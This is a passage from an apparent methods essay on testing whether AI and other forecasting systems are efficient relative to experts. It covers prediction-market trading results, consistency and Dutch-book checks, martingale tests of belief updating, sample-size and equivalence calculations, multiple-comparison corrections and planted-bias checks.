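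The documented records are much less impressive. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models lost an average of only 1.1% in four weeks on Polymarket, where they could choose from the whole market, but this average includes one model that never traded.

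These losses could come from trading costs rather than bad forecasts. Buying and selling prices on these markets often differ by 2 to 5 cents, and one model made 886 trades on Kalshi. Win rates are also misleading. One model won only 10.5% of its settled bets on Polymarket but roughly broke even, as one would expect from buying 10-cent contracts at fair prices. A newer model gained 6% on Polymarket, but only over three days with simulated money, and the simulation filled every order whether or not anyone would have taken the other side. All of these models are now several generations old.

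Other records also show little sign of an advantage. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two large groups of AI agents that traded cryptocurrencies, including 3,505 accounts that used real money. Neither group could predict which way prices would move.

When forecasters beat a market, it may be because few people are trading in it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what an investor would have earned by trading on election models' probabilities. None of the models would have made a profit against Kalshi in the presidential contests, which attracted more than $200 million. The only model that clearly beat Kalshi did so in House races, where the contracts were six days old and had attracted less than a thousandth of the money in Kalshi's election markets.

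### What a fair price would have been

Share trading raises a further problem because economists cannot say that a price was wrong without a theory of what it should have been, including how much extra return investors deserve for taking risks. Every test of market efficiency therefore also tests such a theory, and a failed test could mean that the market is inefficient or that the theory is wrong. The economist Eugene Fama called this the *joint-hypothesis problem*.

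Jia, Yu and colleagues report in *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) that their AI trading system's practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the American stock market gained 14.4%. The account also fell further from its peak than the fund did, so part of the gain may be a reward for taking more risk. The system ran on fixed fallback rules during this period, so the result is poor evidence about the language models.

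*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) separated skill from risk in 91 simulated runs of six models. A median of 78% of the return came from exposure to the market and to well-known types of share. No run had a statistically significant return beyond that. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

Bets at a system's own probabilities mostly avoid the joint-hypothesis problem, because a forecast of 70% can be compared directly with how often the event happens. A market price also depends on interest rates. If a contract pays $1 in a year and savings earn 4% interest, a fair price for a 70% chance is about 67 cents. If 67-cent contracts pay off 70% of the time, the gap may therefore reflect interest rather than mispricing.

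### Paying people to look for errors

In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that markets can't be perfectly efficient if information costs money. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do any, and prices would stop reflecting that information. Prices therefore have to be wrong by enough that traders can earn back what they spend on research.

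Experts need a similar incentive in a betting test. Suppose they can spend up to $70 on each case, and the system gives a 70% probability to each event in a recognisable group whose true chance is 80%. A $70 bet buys 100 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens, for an average profit of $10. If 20 such cases come up, an expert who spots the error can expect to earn $200. An expert who would need ten hours to find the pattern, and can earn $50 an hour elsewhere, has no financial reason to look, so the system would pass despite a 10-point error.

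Testers can pay experts for their research time and give them a starting stake, letting them keep whatever they don't lose. Play money is fine for measuring evidence, but it doesn't pay anyone to look for errors. If a hospital decides after the test that its system is efficient and stops paying people to check it, people will have little reason to look for errors that appear later unless there is a standing offer to take bets against the system.

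### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) defines good reasoning as the absence of exploitable bets. Its goal is a program that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Each day, the program publishes prices for contracts that pay a dollar if a statement is true, and a separate process proves more theorems. A *trader* is any strategy that a computer can compute reasonably quickly and whose orders change smoothly as prices change.

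A program meets the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can exploit its prices. A trader's holdings have a value for each way the unsettled statements could still turn out, given the proofs so far. The trader exploits the prices if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A program that meets the criterion is therefore efficient, in the long run, relative to all quickly computable traders. For example, if no quick method can predict which distant digits of π are 7, the program's probability that each such digit is 7 settles near 10%. The criterion also rules out unlimited riskless profit from probabilities that contradict one another.

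Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a program exists. It simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and finds prices at which their combined orders can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the orders change smoothly with the prices. The program accounts for the traders' orders before setting its prices, which is the opposite of freezing the estimates.

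The program is far too slow to use. The criterion can't serve as a test because it allows a trader to make a billion dollars as long as the profits eventually stop, so no finite record can show that a system violates it. A system could meet the criterion and still lose money to a hospital's nurses for as long as the hospital used it.

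## Tests that do not wait for outcomes

Every test described so far compares the system's estimates with what happened. But a forecast for 2040 won't resolve for years, and we may never know the true value of a complicated chess position. Testers can still find some exploitable errors in these cases by looking for estimates that contradict one another, or for changes in the system's beliefs that someone could have predicted.

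### A profit whoever wins

Suppose a system gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. At those odds, a trader can buy a contract for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the first party loses, and another for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the second loses. Exactly one of them will lose, so the trader spends 80 cents and gets a dollar back. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*.

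The signed errors will be +0.4 for the winner and −0.6 for the loser, so they average −0.1 whatever happens. Anyone who sees both forecasts knows in advance that they are too high on average. Lowering both to 50% is certain to cut the average squared error from 0.26 to 0.25.

The trader doesn't know which forecast is wrong, though. If the first party's true chance is 60%, lowering that forecast makes it worse, and all the improvement comes from the other one.

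### The arbitrage measure

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a general measure of inconsistency. They treat the system's probabilities as an automated dealer's opening prices and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If the system gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

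**−2 · ln( √(p · (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) · q) )**

For forecasts of 60% and 60%, this is about 0.041. That is less than the 20 cents above because the price moves against the trader, who stops after buying about 0.4 of each contract. The same gap from 100% scores higher when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss a total of 100% by 10 points, as do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the first pair scores 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check, and the second scores 0.057.

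The researchers used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 of the questions that a language model had written from news articles. A language model then built sets of related questions, such as a question and its negation, or two questions plus one about both events happening and one about either happening. It also rated how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid odd combinations such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice production, and a further check rejected sets with faulty logic. Each forecasting system answered every question separately.

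The table shows the ten relations and how strongly violations of each correlated with the systems' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent systems tended to be less accurate.

| Relation | What a consistent forecaster's probabilities satisfy | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
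| Paraphrase | The same event gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
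| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditionals | P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) · P(B) + P(A given not B) · P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional probabilities worked well on both sets of questions, while several others provided little information. Part of the overall correlation probably arises because better models tend to be better at everything. The systems' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the arbitrage measure predicted forecasting skill only slightly better than the exam did. A second measure, based on how many standard deviations the forecasts were from consistency, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

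### Newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range. A program then found the most profitable Dutch book. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%.

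The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. However, some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which could have improved their Brier scores.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on consistency. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less consistent, while asking for all 14 probabilities at once removed nearly all of the inconsistency. The second result may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simpler checks, which compared the probabilities of different outcomes within one event.

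Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents. It will be years before anyone can score those forecasts for accuracy.

### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing contradictions from GPT-4o-mini's forecasts would make them more accurate. They replaced each forecast with the one that the arbitrage calculation recommended. The new forecasts were not reliably more accurate. They were more consistent on the relations the researchers had corrected for, but not reliably on others.

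This is consistent with the guarantee in the election example, which applies to the two forecasts together. A tester who scores only the original question, and not the negation written for the test, may see none of the improvement. So whether an inconsistency counts as an exploitable error depends partly on whether the domain includes the related questions.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster on ForecastBench. For each question, they generated related ones and compared several ways of reconciling the answers:

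| Method | Change in Brier score on the original questions |
|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% |
| Average ten runs on the original question | −6.6% |
| Train a small model to reconcile them, using the probabilities alone | −2.7% |
| Train the same model, and also show it the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% |

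The untrained model's answers were perfectly consistent but less accurate than the original forecasts. Most of the best method's improvement came from the reasoning behind the forecasts, and the training needed past outcomes. The result shows that the GPT-5.1 forecaster wasn't efficient relative to people with this software, but the contradictions alone accounted for little of the improvement.

Training a model to forecast real outcomes can also make it more consistent, even when consistency is not a training goal. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that such training reduced a small model's arbitrage violations by 15% overall but increased its violations on negated questions by 46%.

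### Chess engines that contradict themselves

Consistency checks are especially useful for systems too strong for people to grade. For example, a beginner who can't judge a superhuman chess engine's evaluation of a difficult position still knows that rotating the board can't change who is winning if there are no pawns or castling rights.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used rules like this to test Leela Chess Zero, whose evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The researchers also looked at 400,000 positions from a game database. Where a player had only one legal move, making that move should not have changed the evaluation, but it did so by more than 0.25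 in 0.05% of cases. In a position from a master-level game, playing Leela's recommended move cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero.

Stockfish also contradicted itself. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, it had between a seventh and a third as many failures. A program that evolved new positions to maximise the contradiction found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

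Two equivalent boards have the same true value, so averaging their evaluations never increases the mean squared error. If the evaluations differ by 0.5, averaging lowers it by 0.0625. A beginner could apply this correction, but large differences are so rare that it would barely affect Leela's overall accuracy.

### Changes of mind that someone could predict

A forecaster who gives an event 70% today, but expects to give it 80% tomorrow, should move to 80% now. For a rational forecaster, the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs, weighted by their probability, equals today's belief. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. New evidence may change the forecast a lot, but nobody should be able to tell from the present forecast which way it will move on average. The economic forecasters Nordhaus studied failed a test of this kind, because their past revisions predicted later ones.

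He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test language models by fitting a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief:

**change in belief = a + M · starting belief + error**

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call *entrenchment*. For example, with M = 0.05 and a = −0.025, a belief of 90% rises by 2 percentage points on average and a belief of 10% falls by 2. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

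The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept papers at an AI conference. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for contested opinions and 0.086 for paper decisions. However, none of the 18 scores for debate on forecasting questions differed significantly from zero.

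On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. The researchers didn't establish such a link for paper decisions, where the recorded outcome is itself a noisy human judgement. Some of the positive scores may also reflect a change in wording rather than in belief. If a model opens cautiously and states its view plainly only at the end, a reader may mistakenly think its belief has strengthened.

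A positive score may mean that the final belief is too extreme or that the first one wasn't extreme enough, and people need outcomes to decide which to correct.

Beliefs can also drift without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled.

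### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much a forecaster's belief moves with how much the forecaster learns. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in belief. *Uncertainty* is p · (1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability for the event, so it is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the fall in uncertainty.

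In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so movement averages 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

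A forecaster who goes from 40% to 60% and back twice has a movement of 0.16 but is no more certain than before. One such episode could be bad luck, but if it happens repeatedly, the forecaster is probably overreacting to news. The reason is that each step's movement, minus its fall in uncertainty, equals

**(2p − 1) · (p − next p)**

This averages more than zero when beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%. It is always zero when p is exactly 50%, so the test can't detect mistakes in updating from that starting point.

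Augenblick and Rabin found that geopolitical forecasts by more than 3,000 people showed 20% more movement than they should have. Forecasts from a baseball algorithm showed slightly too little movement. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed close to the right amount once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

### Agents choosing experiments

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used both tests on five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models searched existing datasets for the best option, such as a protein variant or a set of reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, they chose a batch of experiments and saw the results. A smaller model read their reasoning and estimated how likely the five models thought each ingredient or setting was to be part of the best combination.

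The models overreacted in every round. Their beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, and the Martingale slope was negative. This happened whether the prompt gave full chemical names or disguised the task completely. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first set of results as after later sets.

He and colleagues had found the opposite, but their models were reasoning without new data. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A few measurements from among 159,129 protein variants are weak evidence.

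### How noise creates a false slope

Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, and errors in measuring it can make a rational model seem to overreact. Suppose a model's belief stays at 50%, but the judge reads it as 40% or 60% at random. The next reading averages 50% in either case, so the belief seems to fall after a reading of 60% and rise after a reading of 40%.

If a rational model's true beliefs have variance V, and the judge's errors have variance s², the measured slope is

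**−s² / (V + s²)**

If true beliefs typically vary by 20 points and errors by 10, that is −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2. The errors also add 2s², or 0.02, to the movement at every step.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the reading from one step earlier:

**corrected slope = Cov(change in belief, previous reading) / Cov(current reading, previous reading)**

The ordinary slope is biased because the error in the current reading affects both the starting belief and the change. The error in the previous reading affects neither the current reading nor the next one, as long as errors at different steps are unrelated. To correct the measure of movement, the researchers estimate the noise from how often one change reverses the last, then subtract it.

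They checked both corrections on a simulated rational agent with a realistic amount of noise. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which wrongly suggested overreaction, while the corrected slope of +0.002 was indistinguishable from zero. The false excess movement also disappeared after correction. This noise makes slopes more negative, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found. If anything, it would have hidden some of the entrenchment.

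The correction works less well if the judge's errors partly carry over from one step to the next, and it can't fix systematic exaggeration. Suppose the judge reads a 70% belief as 90% but reads certainty correctly. If a rational model at 70% then learns the answer, its belief will move to 100% seven times in ten and to zero otherwise, for an average of 70%. Because the judge read the starting belief as 90%, the belief will seem to fall by 20 points on average.

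This concern applies to the biochemistry study, because the measured beliefs were overconfident and the researchers couldn't tell whether the judge or the models were responsible. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices of experiment were also overconfident. But choices can also make a model look more confident than it is, since it may sensibly use a whole batch on an option it considers only 70% likely to be the best.

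### Consistent but wrong

The hospital model that gives every patient a 50% chance of returning would pass all of these tests. It can also give each patient a 50% chance of not returning, so that the two probabilities add up to 100%, and its estimates never change, so there is no movement to explain. Yet the nurses know that its estimates are too low for patients who live alone. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly consistent, but anyone can see that the forecast is too high.

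Software may find contradictions that experts would not have found. A doctor who asks a system for one patient's risk sees only one number and can't tell that the system would have given a contradictory answer to the opposite question, so the system may still be efficient relative to that doctor.

Testers could find out what the doctors can do by letting them ask the system a few extra questions before proposing a correction. Some doctors might think to ask for both the chance that the patient recovers and the chance that the patient doesn't. If the two answers add up to 120%, the doctors can lower both without waiting for the outcome, but they will need their own knowledge of the patient to decide which to lower more.

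## Sample sizes and what a null result shows

Luck affects every test that compares estimates with outcomes. A test with too few cases can miss a real error, and people may mistake its null result for evidence that the system is efficient. Testers should therefore work out how many cases they need before they start.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose testers want to detect a true average of d, such as an average profit per bet, and results vary from case to case with a standard deviation of s. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. This requires

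**n = (2.8 · s / d)²**

A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a test to detect a true effect 80% of the time, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84). Detecting an effect half as large with the same probability takes four times as many cases.

A direction call scores +1 when the expert is right and −1 when the expert is wrong. If guessing would be right half the time, an expert who is right 60% of the time averages 0.2 with a spread of about 1, so detecting that edge takes about (2.8 / 0.2)² = 196 calls. The exact spread is slightly smaller, which reduces this to 194.

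| Calls in the right direction | Share of squared error the calls could remove | Cases for 80% power | Cases for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | 47 | 62 |
| 60% | 4% | 194 | 259 |
| 57% | 2% | 398 | 532 |
| 55% | 1% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | 0.16% | 4,903 | 6,563 |

The second column assumes that all the errors are the same size. It shows that experts who are right 55% of the time could cut the system's mean squared error by only 1%. The same relationship gives a rule of thumb for any single correction that testers fix in advance:

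**n ≈ 7.85 / (share of squared error that the correction could remove)**

When the system's estimates are probabilities, experts who know nothing useful don't have a 50% chance of being right. It takes about 240 cases to detect that events the system gives a 70% chance actually happen 78% of the time.

Comparing two forecasters' accuracy can take many more questions. MacKay (2025) shows in *Who has the best probabilities?* that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard error of the difference in their average Brier scores over N questions is at most δ/√N. If their probabilities typically differ by 15 percentage points, detecting a Brier score gap of 0.02 takes up to about 440 questions, and a gap of 0.01 takes up to about 1,760. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give 350 and 1,400 because they use a one-sided test, which is reasonable if only a gap in one direction matters.

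Many contests are too short by this standard. MacKay won a 2010 football forecasting tournament among mathematicians by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably luck. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated a 64-match contest with 57 entrants, assuming that the actual winner's forecasts were the true probabilities. That entrant still came first only 28% of the time, and would have needed about 576 matches to do so 95% of the time. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) found in simulations that 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in long-term accuracy.

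A test of efficiency can show that an expert's forecasts would improve a system's even when the two are equally accurate. Suppose both have a Brier score of 0.2 and their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points. Comparing their accuracy would not show that either is better, however many questions they answered. But averaging their forecasts would lower the score by 0.0025, or 1.25%, and a test of efficiency would need about 630 questions to detect that the expert has something to add.

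### The Metaculus contests

In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest between its professionals and its best bots, the bots trailed by an average of 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, or about 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is 1.82 points. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions.

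If the true gap is 1.25 points, confirming it would take (2.8 × 18.2 / 1.25)², or about 1,650 questions. At roughly 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take more than five years. Confirming the summer gap of 0.26 points would take about 38,000 questions, or over a century.

Even 38,000 questions is probably too few, because that estimate uses the spread from the spring data. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If summer had about as many questions as spring, the test would need more than 100,000.

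Large gaps take far fewer questions to confirm. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points. The spread was also larger, at about 42 points per question, but 35 questions would have been enough to confirm the gap.

It's better to design a new contest to detect the smallest gap that would change a decision than to use 1.25 or 0.26 as the target, since both numbers could easily be due to luck. The spring contest had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points. With a gap that size, one side's typical probability for the actual outcome would be about 5% higher than the other's.

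The professionals did better by number of wins than by average score. According to Metaculus, they outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If each question were a coin toss, a share at least that far from half would occur less than 1% of the time. But the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal. The professionals may really have been better on most questions without being clearly better overall.

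### What changes the numbers

The formulas assume that every case is independent. If cases come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, testers need to multiply the number of cases by the *design effect*:

**1 + (m − 1) · ρ**

For example, if hydrologists make five calls per storm and the scores have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and detecting a 60% success rate takes about 430 calls instead of 194. This correlation is between the scores rather than the outcomes, so if five rivers always flood together but the experts' calls are unrelated, the scores may be nearly independent.

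The design effect can be large. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models repeated each of 36 programming tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 468 paired results carried only as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones. Karger and colleagues treated ForecastBench's questions as independent and acknowledge that this may overstate how confidently they can tell models apart. They hope the variety of topics keeps the problem small.

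Adding questions doesn't help much if one event affects them all. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, and point out that testers have to vary the forecast dates as well as the outcome dates. If every forecast dates from before the same election, a lucky guess about that election can improve the results in every period.

Testers need fewer questions if they pair the scores, which means giving the system and the experts the same questions and subtracting one score from the other on each. The subtraction cancels out the difficulty both sides share. If the two sides answer different questions, much of the difference in their scores may come from the questions. When the two sides' scores have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the number of questions each side must answer by 90%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on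 a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the method to more than two models and to questions that come in groups.

With only a few experts, it matters whether the claim is about those individuals or about their profession. Suppose hydrologists' true success rates vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table shows two ways to collect 2,000 calls:

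| | Error from the limited number of calls | Error from the limited number of experts | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts, 500 calls each | 1.1 points | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 20 experts, 100 calls each | 1.1 points | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

The error is 1.1 points if the agency is interested only in its own four hydrologists. If it wants to generalise to other hydrologists, the error will be at least 2.5 points, however many more calls those four make.

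Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, unless testers use a method designed for repeated checks, such as a running betting account. Testers can instead plan five checks and require significance at the 1% level each time, which keeps the overall risk below 5%. This simple approach takes about 50% more cases (290 instead of 194 to detect a 60% success rate), though more refined methods need fewer extra cases.

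### Many experts or systems at once

If testers check 20 experts who know nothing, each at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to know something. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 experts, each would have to reach the 0.25% level.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, which gives 666 pairs of models. With 100 items per comparison, correcting for all the pairs with a slightly less strict method raised the smallest reliably detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after the correction would take about three times as many items.

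Another approach is to accept some false findings but limit the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. This rate can be much higher than 5% even when every test uses the 5% level. Suppose 10 of 100 experts can predict a system's errors and each test has 80% power. On average, 8 of those 10 will pass, but so will 4.5 of the other 90 by luck. That makes 12.5 findings, of which 36% are false.

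The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls this rate. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give each one a limit, which is its rank times 5%, divided by the number of tests. They find the last p-value that is within its limit, then accept that one and all those above it in the table. Here is an example with ten experts:

| Expert | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 |
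| B | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| F | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| G to J | all above 0.2 | 0.035 to 0.050 |

D is the last expert within the limit, so A, B, C and D all count as discoveries, even though B misses the limit for second place. E and F would also count without any correction, while only A would count with the Bonferroni correction.

A hospital that wants to know which doctors to consult can control the false discovery rate, because it can tolerate an occasional mistake on its list. One expert who can correct the system is enough to refute efficiency, so testers who want to refute it should control the chance of *any* false alarm. They can use the Bonferroni correction or combine all the experts' corrections into one test.

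Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* tested whether 33 features of about 42 forecasting bots were associated with the bots' results. Four features had p-values below 0.05, though chance alone would produce one or two on average. None of the four remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons.

Testers have to count every comparison they made, not just the interesting ones. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does this automatically for all pairs of models. Testers also need enough resamples. Dominus used 2,000, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005. A Bonferroni correction for all the ForecastBench entries would have required a p-value below 0.0001, which no entry could have reached however good it was.

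### When a test finds nothing

If a test finds no significant sign that experts can correct a system, the system may be efficient, or the test may have been too small to find the error. In the programming experiment, rewording the feedback seemed to improve one model's success rate by 27.6 percentage points. But the test could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more, so the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out the improvement.

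Claims of parity need the same care, because they depend on the size of the test as well as on the forecasters. De Neufville explains that the Forecasting Research Institute uses "parity" to mean that AI systems and superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable. With only ten questions, even the Metaculus bots of mid-2025, which trailed the professionals by 20 points, would usually have been statistically indistinguishable from them. Metaculus warns that its spring 2026 result is not evidence of a tie.

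To claim efficiency, testers need an *equivalence test*, in which they assume there is an exploitable error large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. In an ordinary test, they would assume there is no exploitable error unless the data show one. For an equivalence test, testers choose an equivalence margin, the largest gain they would treat as negligible. They can claim efficiency only if the whole interval for the gain lies below that margin.

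The calculation uses quantities from earlier tests. Let r be the average product of correction and error, divided by the typical size of the correction. The best multiple of the correction lowers mean squared error by r². If the system's typical error is σ, then with n independent cases:

**upper limit on the gain = (r + 1.645 · σ / √n)²**

This is the upper end of a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance that the true gain is higher. The lower end doesn't matter, because the experts have already committed to a direction.

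Suppose the river agency's system has a typical error of 10 cm, so its mean squared error is 100 cm², and the agency sets its margin at 2% of that, or 2 cm². The hydrologists' corrections give r = 0.3 cm. The upper limit is (0.3 + 1.645)² = 3.8 cm² with 100 independent cases, which is above the margin, and (0.3 + 0.82)² = 1.3 cm² with 400, which is below it. An ordinary test would find no significant effect in either study, but only the larger one supports a claim of efficiency.

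If the experts really know nothing, the number of cases that gives an 80% chance of passing is

**n ≈ 6.2 / (margin as a share of the system's mean squared error)**

A 2% margin requires about 310 independent cases. The agency plans 1,460, which will be enough if the design effect from storms is below about 4.7. But if the hydrologists could really remove 1% of the error, which is still below the margin, the system would need about 3,600 independent cases to have an 80% chance of passing. An efficient system can therefore fail the test, and the agency should report that result as inconclusive.

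### Setting the margin

The margin should depend on how the estimates are used. Suppose a retailer pays 10 cents for a planner to review each sales forecast, and every one-unit reduction in mean squared error saves 2 cents per forecast. The review pays for itself only if it lowers mean squared error by at least 5. If the system's mean squared error is 250, the margin is 2%.

An average can hide a small group of serious errors. Suppose a hospital model with a Brier score of 0.2 underestimates risk by 30 percentage points for 1% of patients. Correcting this would lower the overall score by 0.0009, or less than half a percent, which is within a 2% margin. But those patients might die because of the error. The hospital should set a separate margin for any group where mistakes are especially dangerous, and include enough cases from that group in the test. About 20 such patients would probably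 reveal an error this large, but a random sample would need around 2,000 patients to include that many.

Testers should set the margin before they see any results, because it's easy to pick one afterward that the data satisfy. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reports how large a change could have been missed whenever a test finds none, and uses 5 percentage points as a reference. Kaplan says this threshold wasn't fixed before the measurements, so readers have to judge whether it is small enough.

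### Planted biases

A large sample doesn't help if the experts were bored, rushed or confused by the software. Testers can check for this by adding a bias of known size to some of the system's outputs and seeing whether the experts notice.

The planted error should raise the mean squared error by an amount equal to the margin. Shifting every estimate by b adds about b² if the system was unbiased. For the river agency's margin of 2, this means a shift of 1.4 cm in every case, or about 4.5 cm in a tenth of cases. Random shifts test whether experts notice individual estimates that look wrong, while shifts that follow a rule, such as lowering every forecast for rivers fed by melting snow, test whether they can find a pattern.

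Testers can score this without waiting for outcomes. Suppose the hydrologists call 20% of unaltered forecasts "too high". If they say the same about 35% of forecasts that the testers raised by 5 cm, they are noticing some of the shifts. Detecting this difference takes about 135 forecasts of each kind. Using several shift sizes is better than using one, because it shows how large a shift must be before the experts start to notice it. If the hydrologists catch most 10 cm shifts but hardly any 2 cm ones, a null result is little evidence about whether the forecasts contain 2 cm errors that a more skilled or better equipped group could find.

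If experts can't detect a planted bias under good conditions, they can't exploit it, so even the altered system may be efficient relative to them. But they are a weak comparator for errors of that kind. To tell whether experts missed a bias through lack of knowledge or lack of attention, testers can include a few shifts so obvious that any attentive expert would catch them.

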